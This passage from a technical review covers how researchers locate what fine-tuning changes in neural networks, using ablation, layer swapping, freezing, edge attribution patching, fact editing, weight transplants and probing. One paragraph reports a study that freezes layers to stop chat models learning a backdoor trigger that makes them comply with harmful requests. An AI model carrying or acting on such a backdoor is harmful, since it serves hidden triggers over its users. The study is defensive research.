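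Suppose that fine-tuning the statement-judging model did not change layer 12, which identifies the city, but greatly changed layer 31, making it favour the words "TRUE" and "FALSE". The model would still be unable to judge the statements without layer 12. Restoring layer 31's old weights might change only the format of its answers.

### Interventions on layers

Researchers test whether a layer matters by interfering with it. In a necessity test, they remove something and check whether performance falls. In a sufficiency test, they supply or keep only that thing and check whether performance holds up.

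| Intervention | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets a layer's contribution to zero in the finished model | Whether the task needs the layer |
| Swapping back | Puts a layer's old weights into the further-trained model | Whether the new skill needs the change |
| Swapping forward | Puts a layer's new weights into the base model | Whether the change is sufficient for the skill |
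| Freezing | Keeps a layer's old weights while the other layers train | Whether learning needs to change the layer |
| Selective training | Trains one block of layers and freezes the rest | Whether changing that block is sufficient for learning |

Ablation, swapping and freezing can all mislead. If two layers do the same job, removing either one may have no effect, so both look unnecessary. Ablation and swapping also give the layers above inputs unlike those in training, and performance may fall for that reason alone. Freezing avoids this mismatch because the other layers adapt during training. But they may then learn to do what the frozen layer would normally have done, which hides its usual role.

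### Layers that the finished model needs

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It covered four versions of each model: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, one trained on the outputs of a stronger model, and one trained with RL. Accuracy on mathematics depended heavily on layer 23 in Qwen and on layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing one of these layers cut accuracy by 60% to 80%, and the same layers were critical in nearly every version. On trivia questions, removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most 10% to 30%, apart from a few layers at the very bottom or top that the models need to write coherent text.

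The role of the critical layers is less clear. Nepal and colleagues associate them with reasoning, but their sample answers suggest a role in arithmetic. In one problem, the model has to work out how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen's base model set up the calculation correctly but worked out 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama's base model also had the right approach but gave 20 ÷ 8 as 4 instead of 2.5. These are single examples.

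The study shows that post-training did not make the network rely on new layers, but the improvement in mathematics could still have come from changes elsewhere.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, divided the layers of models that answer questions about images into early, middle and late thirds. Skipping a single layer of the base model hurt its performance on written mathematics problems most when that layer was in the late third. But both SFT and RL changed the weights of the middle third most. So in these models, the layers whose weights changed most were not the ones that reasoning depended on most.

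### Edge attribution patching

Ablating whole layers is a coarse test, since a layer has many parts and the task may use only some of them. A finer method treats the network as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), the feed-forward blocks and the output scores. The edges are the connections from each node to every later one through the residual stream. Researchers could test an edge by activation patching, which replaces the value it carries with the value from a corrupted input, such as a film review with the word "tedious" masked. But GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if the three inputs of each attention head count separately, and Llama-2-7B has about 1.6 million, so testing each one would take far too many runs.

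Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once from gradients:

$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\;\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\big(a_u(x)-a_u(x')\big)\cdot\nabla_v\,\mathcal M(x)\;\right|$$

Here $a_u(x)$ is what node $u$ contributes to the input of node $v$, and $x'$ is the corrupted version of $x$. The metric $\mathcal M$ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one, and $\nabla_v\,\mathcal M$ is its gradient with respect to $v$'s input. An edge scores highly if corruption changes $u$'s contribution and the metric is sensitive to that change.

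The estimate assumes that effects are linear, and it can be far off when they aren't. Suppose an edge's value is 3 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted one, and that value passes through a logistic function. The function's output falls from 0.95 to 0.50, a change of 0.45. Its slope at 3 is 0.045, so the estimated change is $3\times0.045$, or about 0.14.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) used EAP to test whether the layers that change most are also the most important. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation. Hidden states, compared using CKA, changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They also measured how much each layer's attention patterns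 changed. They then ran EAP on the fine-tuned models, kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task, and added up the scores in each layer.

The most important edges were concentrated in a few layers, and these were not generally the layers that had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relation between change and importance as weak but give no correlation coefficient. A coefficient from any one model would be imprecise because it would be based on so few layers. With the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, even a correlation of 0.45 would not differ significantly from zero.

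They measured concentration with an entropy score that is 1 when all layers are equally important and 0 when a single layer has all the importance. Importance scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, which in a 16-layer model would correspond to an even spread over about three to eight layers. Attention changes were more widely spread. However, the importance totals include only the top 400 edges, while the attention totals include every head, so importance would tend to look more concentrated even if the underlying distributions were alike.

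Because EAP is an approximation, Li and colleagues checked the chosen edges with real interventions. To test necessity, they patched corrupted values into the 400 chosen edges. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. Patching the chosen edges reduced performance more in all twelve combinations of model and task, by 13 to 38 percentage points. To test sufficiency, they kept only the chosen edges and set the rest to zero, and the models retained at least 90% of their performance.

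In Llama-2-7B, corrupting 400 random edges reduced performance by more than half. This is puzzling because a random set of 400 would contain almost none of the top 400, and the model did well with nearly all edges outside the top 400 set to zero. A corrupted signal can push a model toward wrong outputs in a way that a missing signal does not, which may be part of the explanation. The chosen edges still beat the random ones in both tests, so the ranking contains information about what the model uses, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

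As with ablation, much of what EAP identifies may come from pre-training. The study therefore shows that large changes don't reliably show which parts the finished model needs, but it doesn't test whether the large changes near the output were necessary.

### Changes that the new skill needs

Zhao and colleagues' similarity scores showed the largest changes near the output. To test more directly which layers matter, they also swapped blocks of layers between base and SFT models. Swapping early or late blocks tended to lower performance, while swapping middle blocks occasionally raised it. They suggest that the late layers are tightly matched to their neighbours and that the middle layers hold most of what the model learned during SFT.

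The effects are too small to support much of this. For OLMo 2 13B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small effects to how little the two models differ. The choice of test may also matter, because swapping layers can locate a gain only if there is one. A test of instruction following, which SFT is meant to improve, would be more informative than a test of knowledge from pre-training.

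Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer pattern. They fine-tuned five models on five datasets each, then restored the original weights of a few neighbouring layers and measured how much the error on test data rose. The layers whose restoration raised the error most were largely the same for every dataset, and their location could be predicted before fine-tuning. For each layer of the original model, they computed the average CKA between its hidden states and those of nearby layers. A low value means that the model's representation changes sharply at that depth. Restoring layers with lower CKA tended to raise the error more, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97.

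Liu and colleagues describe these layers as the ones that fine-tuning modifies most, but they measured the shift between different layers of one model before fine-tuning, and the harm from undoing the training. Neither measurement shows how far a layer moved during training, so the result does not establish that change and importance go together. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the sharp shifts came between layers 8 and 14 of 32, with little shift after layer 15. If hidden states in that model change most near the output, as they do in most language models after SFT, the result is further evidence that the largest changes are not the most important ones.

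The correlations also call for some caution. All five models had already gone through instruction tuning. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, the correlations ranged only from −0.31 to 0.15, so the link may result from that tuning rather than being a general property of pre-trained networks. Neighbouring layers also have similar scores, and the researchers swapped overlapping groups of layers, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent observations. Restoring a low layer also disturbs the input of every layer above it, so it can do more harm than restoring a high one.

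Li, Li and Zhou swapped thirds of the network between SFT and RL checkpoints from three training recipes. Putting the middle and late thirds of the RL model into the SFT model raised accuracy on written mathematics by 3, 1 and 4 percentage points. No other combination improved accuracy in all three recipes, and the researchers conclude that RL's useful changes lie in the middle and late layers. This conclusion fits poorly with a result from the MMR1 recipe, where copying only the early third raised accuracy from 60% to 79%, compared with 62% for the complete RL model.

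### Freezing layers during training

The same study provides what looks like the best evidence that late changes matter. Li, Li and Zhou repeated the RL stage of one recipe three times, each time freezing a different third of the network. They report that freezing the late third eliminated the gains. Their scores, in percent, do not support so strong a claim:

| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
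|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| RL, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| RL, early third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| RL, middle third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| RL, late third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

The reasoning score is accuracy on written mathematics problems. The vision-to-reasoning score counts problems the model solves both from a picture and from a written description of it. With the late third frozen, RL still produced the whole gain in reasoning and six of the eight points in vision-to-reasoning. That run scored lowest of the three frozen runs on both measures, so late changes may help a little. But all the scores are whole percentages, which would fit a test of about 100 questions. If so, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and most of the differences between the frozen runs could be due to chance.

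The results on the study's three public benchmarks don't support the claim either. On MathVista, RL raised the score from 46.5% to 48.1%, and the run with the late third of the layers frozen reached 47.9%. On MathVision, RL itself lowered the score. On MathVerse, all three runs with frozen layers scored lower than the model had before RL, and the run with the early third frozen scored lowest.

Liu and colleagues used freezing to keep chat models from learning a backdoor, a trigger phrase in the fine-tuning data that makes the model comply with harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, 35.0% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to such requests were fully harmful. Freezing the five layers with the sharpest shifts reduced this to 9.0%, and freezing the five with the smallest shifts reduced it to 17.7%. The order was the same in two other models. Freezing either set helped, perhaps just because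 less of the network could learn the backdoor, but the choice of layers also mattered.

Changes can also matter because they damage other skills. Li and colleagues found that training on one task usually hurt performance on a different kind of task, and hurt it more when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 edges. To test whether the shared parts were responsible, they froze the components that both tasks used and trained the rest of the network on the first task. They tested nine combinations of model and tasks, using Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B. In all nine, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

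This is good evidence that freezing those components protects the second task, but weaker evidence that the overlap is why it works, because the comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen components would also have limited how much the model changed, and might have preserved some of its performance on the second task. The gains also need to be weighed against any loss on the task being learned.

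### Training only some layers

Training only some layers can show where changes are enough for learning. Zhao and colleagues divided OLMo 2 models into five equal blocks and trained different combinations with LoRA, keeping the number of trainable weights about the same. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the 7B model, training only the second block from the input gave 37.5% accuracy, against 28% for training all layers. In the 13B model, training the middle three blocks gave 30%, against 27% for all layers. In the 32B model, training the second and third blocks gave 32%, against 29%.

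The 9.5-point difference in the 7B model is too large to be due to chance in which questions were tested, but the 3-point differences may not be. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which puts the standard error of such a difference at about 1.8 points. Zhao and colleagues also tried several combinations and reported the best one for each size, which exaggerates the benefit because the scores are noisy. The runs also differed in more than location, because the total number of trainable weights was fixed and a single block therefore got several times as many per layer as it would when all layers train.

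Comparing single blocks avoids that last problem. Zhao and colleagues divided the 13B model into ten blocks and used ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises toxic text. Accuracy rose from 45% when they trained the lowest block to 48% for the fifth, then fell to 38% for the block nearest the output. The worst block to train was therefore in the region where ordinary SFT changes hidden states most. However, all ten scores are below the 50% that guessing would give if the two labels were equally common, so they may reflect something other than skill at the task.

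Other researchers have reached different answers. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics one layer at a time. Training higher layers produced larger gains in mathematics and smaller losses on general questions, though the gains were only about one or two percentage points. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, continued the pre-training of Qwen3-0.6B on Chinese text. On a Chinese exam benchmark, the model scored 29.4% when they trained the lower half of its layers, 26.6% when they trained the whole model, and 25.4% when they trained the upper half. The exam has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and the last two scores are barely higher.

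Part of the disagreement may come from what each model had to learn. Chinese text may require changes to how a small model processes its input, while mathematics training might mostly require new ways of combining what the model already represents. The studies also differ in model, training method and number of layers trained at once, and none of them varies these factors one at a time. They don't yet support a general rule about which depth is best to train, but they do show that good results often don't require changing the layers that ordinary training changes most.

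Zhang and colleagues also report that the layers important for mathematics and code moved upwards after fine-tuning, which seems to contradict Nepal and colleagues' finding that the critical layers stayed stable. But Zhang and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores normal hidden states in a run on noisy input, to test whether those states are sufficient to recover the answer, while Nepal and colleagues used ablation, which tests whether a layer is necessary. A model could still need the same layer for arithmetic while more of the information that recovers its answers appears higher up. The studies also used different models, so finding out whether the results conflict would require running both tests on the same checkpoints.

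### Where a fact is and where to change it

The clearest warning against inferring too much from location comes from research on editing facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J answers correctly, such as which country a city is in. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate how much of the information passes through the feed-forward blocks at each depth. They then edited the fact at various layers with ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer.

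Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between where tracing locates a fact and where editing it works best, although the two should match if an edit works by overwriting a stored fact. In a statistical model of editing success, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation and the tracing result explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

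ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. This makes the near-perfect figure for layer choice less remarkable, and it also left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing facts and strengthening them. Across these tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

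The residual stream helps to explain how an edit can outweigh a stored fact without changing it. Suppose a model completes "Paris is located in", and the score for "France" minus the score for "Italy" is the sum of what the layers add. Layer 6 adds 1 and layer 17 adds 4, so the total is 5 and the model answers "France". Tracing would place most of the fact at layer 17. If an edit makes layer 6 add −10 instead of 1, the total becomes −6 and the model answers "Italy", although layer 17 still adds 4.

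Hase and colleagues propose this kind of overriding as an explanation but didn't test it. Real layers also respond to what earlier layers have added, so their contributions don't simply sum as in the example. More generally, tracing shows which hidden states carry information about the fact, while editing shows which weights can change the answer.

Fine-tuning changes whichever weights reduce the error, and these may not be the ones that hold the relevant knowledge. A large change near the output could override what the middle layers contribute without erasing it. Later layers could also amplify a small change in a middle layer, giving it a large effect.

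Later work has narrowed Hase and colleagues' conclusion but not overturned it. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared ordinary language models with ones that fill in hidden words over several rounds. In both kinds, tracing averaged over many facts pointed to feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Editing also worked best in roughly that region, but the two ranges of layers only partly overlapped, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by trying different layers. Hase and colleagues tested individual facts, and averages can agree in this way even when tracing reveals little about each fact.

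A better account of how a model retrieves facts may be more useful than causal tracing for choosing which weights to edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares ways of making that choice when changing facts about athletes. Selecting the weights by hand harmed other abilities less than using causal tracing or editing without any localisation. On a second dataset, with more varied facts, the choice made little difference to general ability, but a selection based on where the model retrieves facts was still the best at changing the target facts while preserving others.

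## Which parts of a network carry what transfers to a new task?

Researchers use transplants to find out which parts of a trained network help it learn a new task. They copy some of the trained weights into a new network, set the rest to random values, and train the new network on the new task. Swapping layers between finished checkpoints doesn't test what helps a network learn.

In early experiments on image networks, researchers copied layers from different depths into another network, and the lowest layers transferred best. In recent experiments on transformers, they copy components such as attention blocks separately. The attention blocks often provide most of the benefit, but the result depends on the data and on the network that receives the weights.

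Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, sort a transformer's weights into three groups and compare these starting points:

| Starting point | Embeddings and unembedding | Attention blocks | Feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Attention only | Random | Trained | Random |
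| Feed-forward only | Random | Random | Trained |
| No transfer | Random | Random | Random |

All four networks then get the same training on the new task. If the attention-only network does as well as the one with full transfer, copying the attention weights is enough to get the full benefit. If a network with copied weights does worse than the one with no transfer, the copied weights made learning harder.

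### Copying the lower layers of image networks

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer image classifier on each half. They then copied the first $n$ layers of the network trained on A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights.

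If the new network does worse than the original network B, the copied features may be too specific to A. But cutting a network in two can also do damage, because neighbouring layers learn to work together and new upper layers may fail to relearn that fit. Yosinski and colleagues therefore added a control, in which they copied the first $n$ layers of network B and retrained the rest on B again. Since the task is the same, any loss in the control comes from the cut. With $a$ for accuracy, the total loss splits into two parts:

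$$a_{B}-a_{A\to B}=\underbrace{(a_{B}-a_{B\to B})}_{\text{broken co-adaptation}}+\underbrace{(a_{B\to B}-a_{A\to B})}_{\text{features specific to A}}$$

The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. With three to five copied layers, most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation, and with six or seven, most came from features specific to A. Without the control, the losses in the middle of the network would have looked like evidence of specialised features.

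Transfer also depended on how similar the tasks were. Copying seven layers lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the halves were random, and by 25 when A contained man-made objects and B natural ones. Even so, layers from a distant task were better than frozen random layers. With three or more frozen random layers, accuracy was close to chance.

When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers train as well, the losses in accuracy disappeared. Networks that started with layers from A beat the original network B by 1.6 points on average, and copying more layers helped slightly more. The controls trained for just as long without a similar improvement, so the gain came from the earlier training on A. Upper layers that are too specialised to use frozen can therefore still be a good starting point.

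### Features or low-level statistics?

Neyshabur and colleagues tried to separate feature reuse from low-level statistics. They fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays, and compared it with networks trained from random weights. They then cut the photographs, clip art and drawings into blocks and shuffled the blocks. In the most extreme version, they scattered the colour values of single pixels, which preserved only the overall distribution of values.

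As the blocks got smaller, the relative advantage in accuracy from pre-training shrank for photographs and clip art, as one would expect if it came from recognisable features, but not for line drawings. The effect on learning speed was clearer. Pre-trained networks learned at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, while networks with random starting weights slowed drastically on small blocks.

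The two benefits also developed at different times. When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from successive pre-training checkpoints, the gain in speed levelled off around checkpoint 10, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about checkpoint 60.

They attribute the benefit that remains after the images are shuffled to the images' low-level statistics. They also cite earlier work that attributes part of the benefit of transfer to the scale of the pre-trained weights, since networks train better when their initial weights are a suitable size. Shuffling the images can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't change the scale of the pre-trained weights.

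Neyshabur and colleagues also found that layers nearer the output are more sensitive to disturbances to their weights, which they take as a sign that the lower layers hold the general, reusable features. But their measure of how critical a layer is partly reflects how much the layer changed, because it grows with the distance the layer's weights moved during training.

### Attention or feed-forward blocks

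Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, divided transformers into components. They first trained each model on procedural data, which are sequences generated by a simple rule and contain no words or facts. In the SET task, for example, the model reads a random sequence and must repeat it without duplicates, so 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. They then trained the model on a retrieval task, in which it reads 30 markers, each followed by a value, and must give the value for one of the markers.

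With no transfer, the model got 11.3% of the retrieval questions right. Full transfer from SET raised this only to 18.9%, while copying just the attention weights raised it to 88.9%. The models were tiny, with two layers and hidden states of 16 numbers. The scores are averages over ten random seeds.

Those averages probably don't describe a typical run, because the standard deviations are about 27 points for both kinds of transfer. This spread would result if full transfer had reached about 95% in one run and stayed near 11% in the other nine, while attention-only transfer had succeeded in nine runs and failed in one. If so, copying only the attention weights made success much more likely, rather than raising every run by 70 points.

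The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for several kinds of procedural data. IDENTITY means copying a sequence, REVERSE means writing it backwards, UNION means merging two sequences without duplicates, and STACK means tracking a pile of items as they are added and removed.

| First-stage data | Retrieval: full | Retrieval: attention only | Retrieval: feed-forward only | Sorting: full | Sorting: attention only | Sorting: feed-forward only |
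|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | – | – | 82.7 | – | – |
| SET | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 | 93.5 | 98.1 | 73.5 |
| IDENTITY | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 | 19.9 | 91.3 | 74.5 |
| REVERSE | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 | 16.7 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| STACK | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 | 21.3 | 77.5 | 71.0 |
| UNION | 9.8 | 11.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 76.4 | 72.3 |

Training on correctly nested brackets of four types gave the opposite result for retrieval. Full transfer scored 98.3%, attention-only transfer 11.6% and feed-forward-only transfer 8.7%. The attention and feed-forward blocks may work only together here, but position embeddings, which encode each token's position, could also explain the difference. Shinnick and colleagues, whose shorter paper reports some of the same experiments, included position embeddings in full transfer only if the first-stage sequences were long enough. The bracket sequences had 128 tokens, enough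 for the 61-token retrieval prompts, while SET sequences had about 40 at most.

### Shuffled data and shuffled weights

To check that the rule behind the data matters, Jiang and colleagues took the kind of procedural data that had worked best for each task and shuffled the tokens within each sequence. This kept the same tokens but destroyed their order, and the benefit disappeared.

They also tested whether the scale of the weights explains the gain by shuffling the trained weights within each layer before the second stage, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Retrieval fell from 98.9% to 17.2%, close to the 11.3% for no transfer, so the arrangement of the weights is essential for that task. Sorting fell only from 98.7% to 94.2%, against 82.7% for no transfer. It kept almost three quarters of the average gain, so much of the benefit for sorting may come from the scale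 of the weights.

Another possible explanation is that procedural training simply makes attention more focused, so that each head draws on only a few tokens. Copying only the three most focused heads worked about as well as, or better than, copying all the attention weights, while copying the three least focused was little better than no transfer. But when Jiang and colleagues forced three heads in a fresh network to be equally focused, retrieval improved much less. Transfer seems to depend on which tokens the heads attend to, as well as on how focused they are.

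Jiang and colleagues also combined attention blocks from the SET model with feed-forward blocks from a model trained on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. The combined network averaged 89.3% across retrieval, sorting and two kinds of addition, compared with 80.6% for SET attention alone and 57.4% for no transfer.

Most of the improvement over SET attention alone came from the task of adding numbers with their digits reversed, where accuracy rose from 54.4% to 82.9%. But a network with no transfer already averaged 76.4% on that task, with large differences between seeds, so the second source may have mostly offset harm from the SET attention weights. Repeating the experiment with shuffled feed-forward weights would show whether the arrangement of those weights mattered.

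### Language, code and molecules

Jiang and colleagues then used larger, 12-layer models and trained them on real text and code after the procedural stage. Copying only the feed-forward blocks worked best for English text, while copying only the attention blocks worked best for Java code without documentation. Full transfer worked best for documented code and mathematics problems, which both mix ordinary language with formal structure.

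On C4, a collection of web text, the model with full transfer matched the no-transfer baseline using 55% of the text. With only the feed-forward blocks copied, it needed only 42%. This is puzzling because many researchers think that feed-forward blocks store facts, and procedural data contains no facts about the world.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, got a different result for web text. They first train models to predict how a grid of cells changes over time. Each sequence follows a new random rule, which the model has to infer from the sequence. They then reset some of the weights to random values before training on language or code.

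Resetting the attention weights did the most harm for both web text and code. Keeping the feed-forward and normalisation weights made results worse on web text but hardly mattered for code. Both studies include web text, so the target domain alone can't explain why feed-forward blocks helped in one and hurt in the other. The studies also differ in first-stage data and model size. Jiang and colleagues' C4 models have 124 million parameters, while most of Lee and colleagues' main experiments use models with 1.6 billion.

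Lee and colleagues found heads in the attention blocks that could plausibly carry the benefit. These heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps a model continue a repeated pattern. The researchers set a threshold for this behaviour that only 1% of heads in random networks exceed, and roughly 22% of heads in the trained models exceeded it. This shows that the heads existed before language training began, but not that they caused the later improvement.

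Weight scale explains little of the benefit of cellular-automaton training in this study. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 17.83 for a 400-million-parameter model with no transfer and 16.32 after cellular-automaton training. A model whose random weights matched only simple statistics of the trained weights scored 17.77.

*Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to chemistry with a model of about 44 million parameters. After procedural training, the model learned to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat from a text description of its structure. When the procedural task was nested brackets, brackets that may cross, or reversed sequences, copying only the attention weights worked at least as well as full transfer. Copying only the feed-forward weights lost most of the benefit.

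For a fourth kind of data, the model had to work out the shortest paths between points in a random graph. Neither component alone recovered the benefit of full transfer. Cellular automata gave no significant benefit in any version, although they had helped Lee and colleagues' language models.

Useful structure can therefore be in some components and not others, which a comparison of whole layers would miss. If the attention blocks carry the benefit and the feed-forward blocks cancel it, transplanting complete layers could show little transfer at any depth. These studies copied or reset a component in all layers at once, so they don't show whether depth also matters. Copying the attention blocks from only the lower or upper half of a network would test the effects of component and depth together.

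### When trained weights get in the way

A network that has learned its first task very well can do worse on a new task than it would have with no transfer. Jiang and colleagues' models reached 82.7% on sorting with no transfer, 19.9% after full transfer from IDENTITY, and 91.3% with only the attention weights transferred. Full transfer from REVERSE, STACK or UNION also gave about 20%.

The feed-forward blocks alone don't explain the serious damage, since copying only them from these models still gave 71% to 75% on sorting. The damage appeared only when all the trained parts were together. One possible reason is that the complete network keeps carrying out its old procedure and is hard to train out of it. Yosinski and colleagues found that separating layers that had learned together could do harm, whereas here the harm may come from keeping such parts together.

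Another possible explanation is how the embeddings were initialized. In full transfer, every token in the new task started with the same average embedding, while Shinnick and colleagues describe the partial transplants as starting with random ones. A network that starts with identical embeddings can't yet distinguish tokens, which may slow its learning. This can't explain every failure, since full transfer from brackets worked very well for retrieval.

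Friedemann and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the token embeddings random and fixed during procedural training, and they still found that too much of this training did harm. With 128 types of nested bracket, 6,000 training steps reduced the later error on molecules by 9.6% compared with no transfer. After 24,000 steps, the model had learned the brackets almost perfectly, but its error on molecules was 13.3% higher than with no transfer. When they copied only the attention weights, the benefit from both kinds of bracket data lasted even at the longest training times. The benefit from reversed sequences and shortest paths faded more slowly than with full transfer but eventually disappeared.

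How much the first stage of training changes a network is therefore a poor guide to how much that stage helps the next. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a case where first-stage training strongly changed the attention weights, but learning language afterwards changed them as much as it did when starting from random weights.

### What a transplant can show

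The result of a transplant also depends on the receiving network. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) copies weights from an ordinary image transformer into one that computes attention with a different formula. Most of the benefit came from copying the feed-forward blocks, while copying the attention weights alone gave no reliable benefit. Attention weights that suit one formula may be useless with another, even if the original network relied heavily on them.

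*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) identifies attention as the main carrier and finds little or no gain from feed-forward weights. But its networks came close to the result of full transfer only when they also received the trained normalisation and embedding weights. A weak result for attention alone can therefore mean that the attention weights lack the other weights they were trained with. The control from Yosinski and colleagues would help here too. Researchers could copy only the attention blocks of a SET model, retrain the network on SET, and measure how much performance is lost by separating attention from the other trained weights.

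Model size also limits the evidence, because the most striking differences between components come from the two-layer models. Jiang and colleagues found that procedural training still helped models with 1.3 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues found the same at 3 billion, but those results concern whole-model transfer. Developers have used partial transplants in much larger models, including the 250-billion-parameter model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). They copied 5.69 billion parameters from its predecessor, including embeddings and many attention weights. They chose these largely because the vocabulary and matrix shapes matched, so the choice is little evidence of where the older model stored its knowledge.

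A transplant measures how useful weights are after more training. It doesn't show what the original network represented, because training can rewrite the copied weights and build new features around them. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) compares transplants with probes in BERT. Probes on the hidden states of the first six layers scored near chance on every task tested, but keeping those layers' weights, resetting all the others and fine-tuning the whole network gave large gains in accuracy.

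## What does a probe on a layer show?

A low probe score can understate how useful a layer is for later training, as it did in BERT. A high score can also mislead, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels, the input words alone may be enough to predict the answer, or the network may not use the information the probe finds. Checking for these problems sometimes changes which layer looks best.

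### A probing experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know at which layers of the statement-judging model truth is decodable.

1. Collect several thousand statements about cities, half true and half false. Put each city in either the training set or the test set, because a probe could otherwise score well by remembering cities.
2. Run the statements through the model with its weights frozen, and save the hidden state at the final colon after every layer.
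3. Train a separate classifier on each layer's hidden states. The usual choice is a linear probe, $p(z\mid h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$, where $z$ is the label. Only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ change during this training.
4. Score each probe on the test statements.
5. Plot the scores against depth to get a depth profile.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probing score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and its training data. An accuracy of 87.8%, his example, means little without something to compare it with.

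### Trained probes and the logit lens

The logit lens reads a middle layer without training anything. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the layer's hidden state and picks the token with the highest score, which is the token the model would output if it skipped the remaining layers. The lens has no weights of its own to fit, so it can't learn the task. But it only detects information already in the form the output layer uses.

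The logit lens can completely miss information that a probe finds. Consider a toy model without normalisation, whose hidden states have three coordinates. The unembedding rows are $(3,0,0)$ for "TRUE", $(-3,0,0)$ for "FALSE" and $(0,0,1)$ for "the". After layer 20 the hidden state is $(0,t,1)$, where $t$ is $1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones. The three scores are 0, 0 and 1, so the lens returns "the" for every statement and its accuracy is zero. A probe that reads the second coordinate is right every time. Layer 25 then copies $t$ into the first coordinate, which gives $(t,t,1)$. The correct answer now scores 3, and both methods reach 100%.

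The lens would place truth at layer 25, and trained probes would place it at layer 20 or earlier. Both profiles are correct, but the lens profile shows where the model's answer takes its final form. A low lens score in the middle of a network therefore isn't evidence that the information is missing. The tuned lens, which Barez and colleagues also cover, learns a transform for each layer to narrow this gap, but its trained weights, like a probe's, could learn some of the task. Neither lens suits properties that don't correspond to an output token, such as whether a word in the input is a noun.

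### Has the probe learned the task itself?

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example of the problem. A part-of-speech probe could memorise that the embedding of "walk" goes with the label "verb", without using any information about the word's role in its sentence.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) propose a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. These labels are unrelated to the network's training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

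They applied it to the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings. The task used 45 parts of speech and about 40,000 training sentences. The table gives accuracies in percent.

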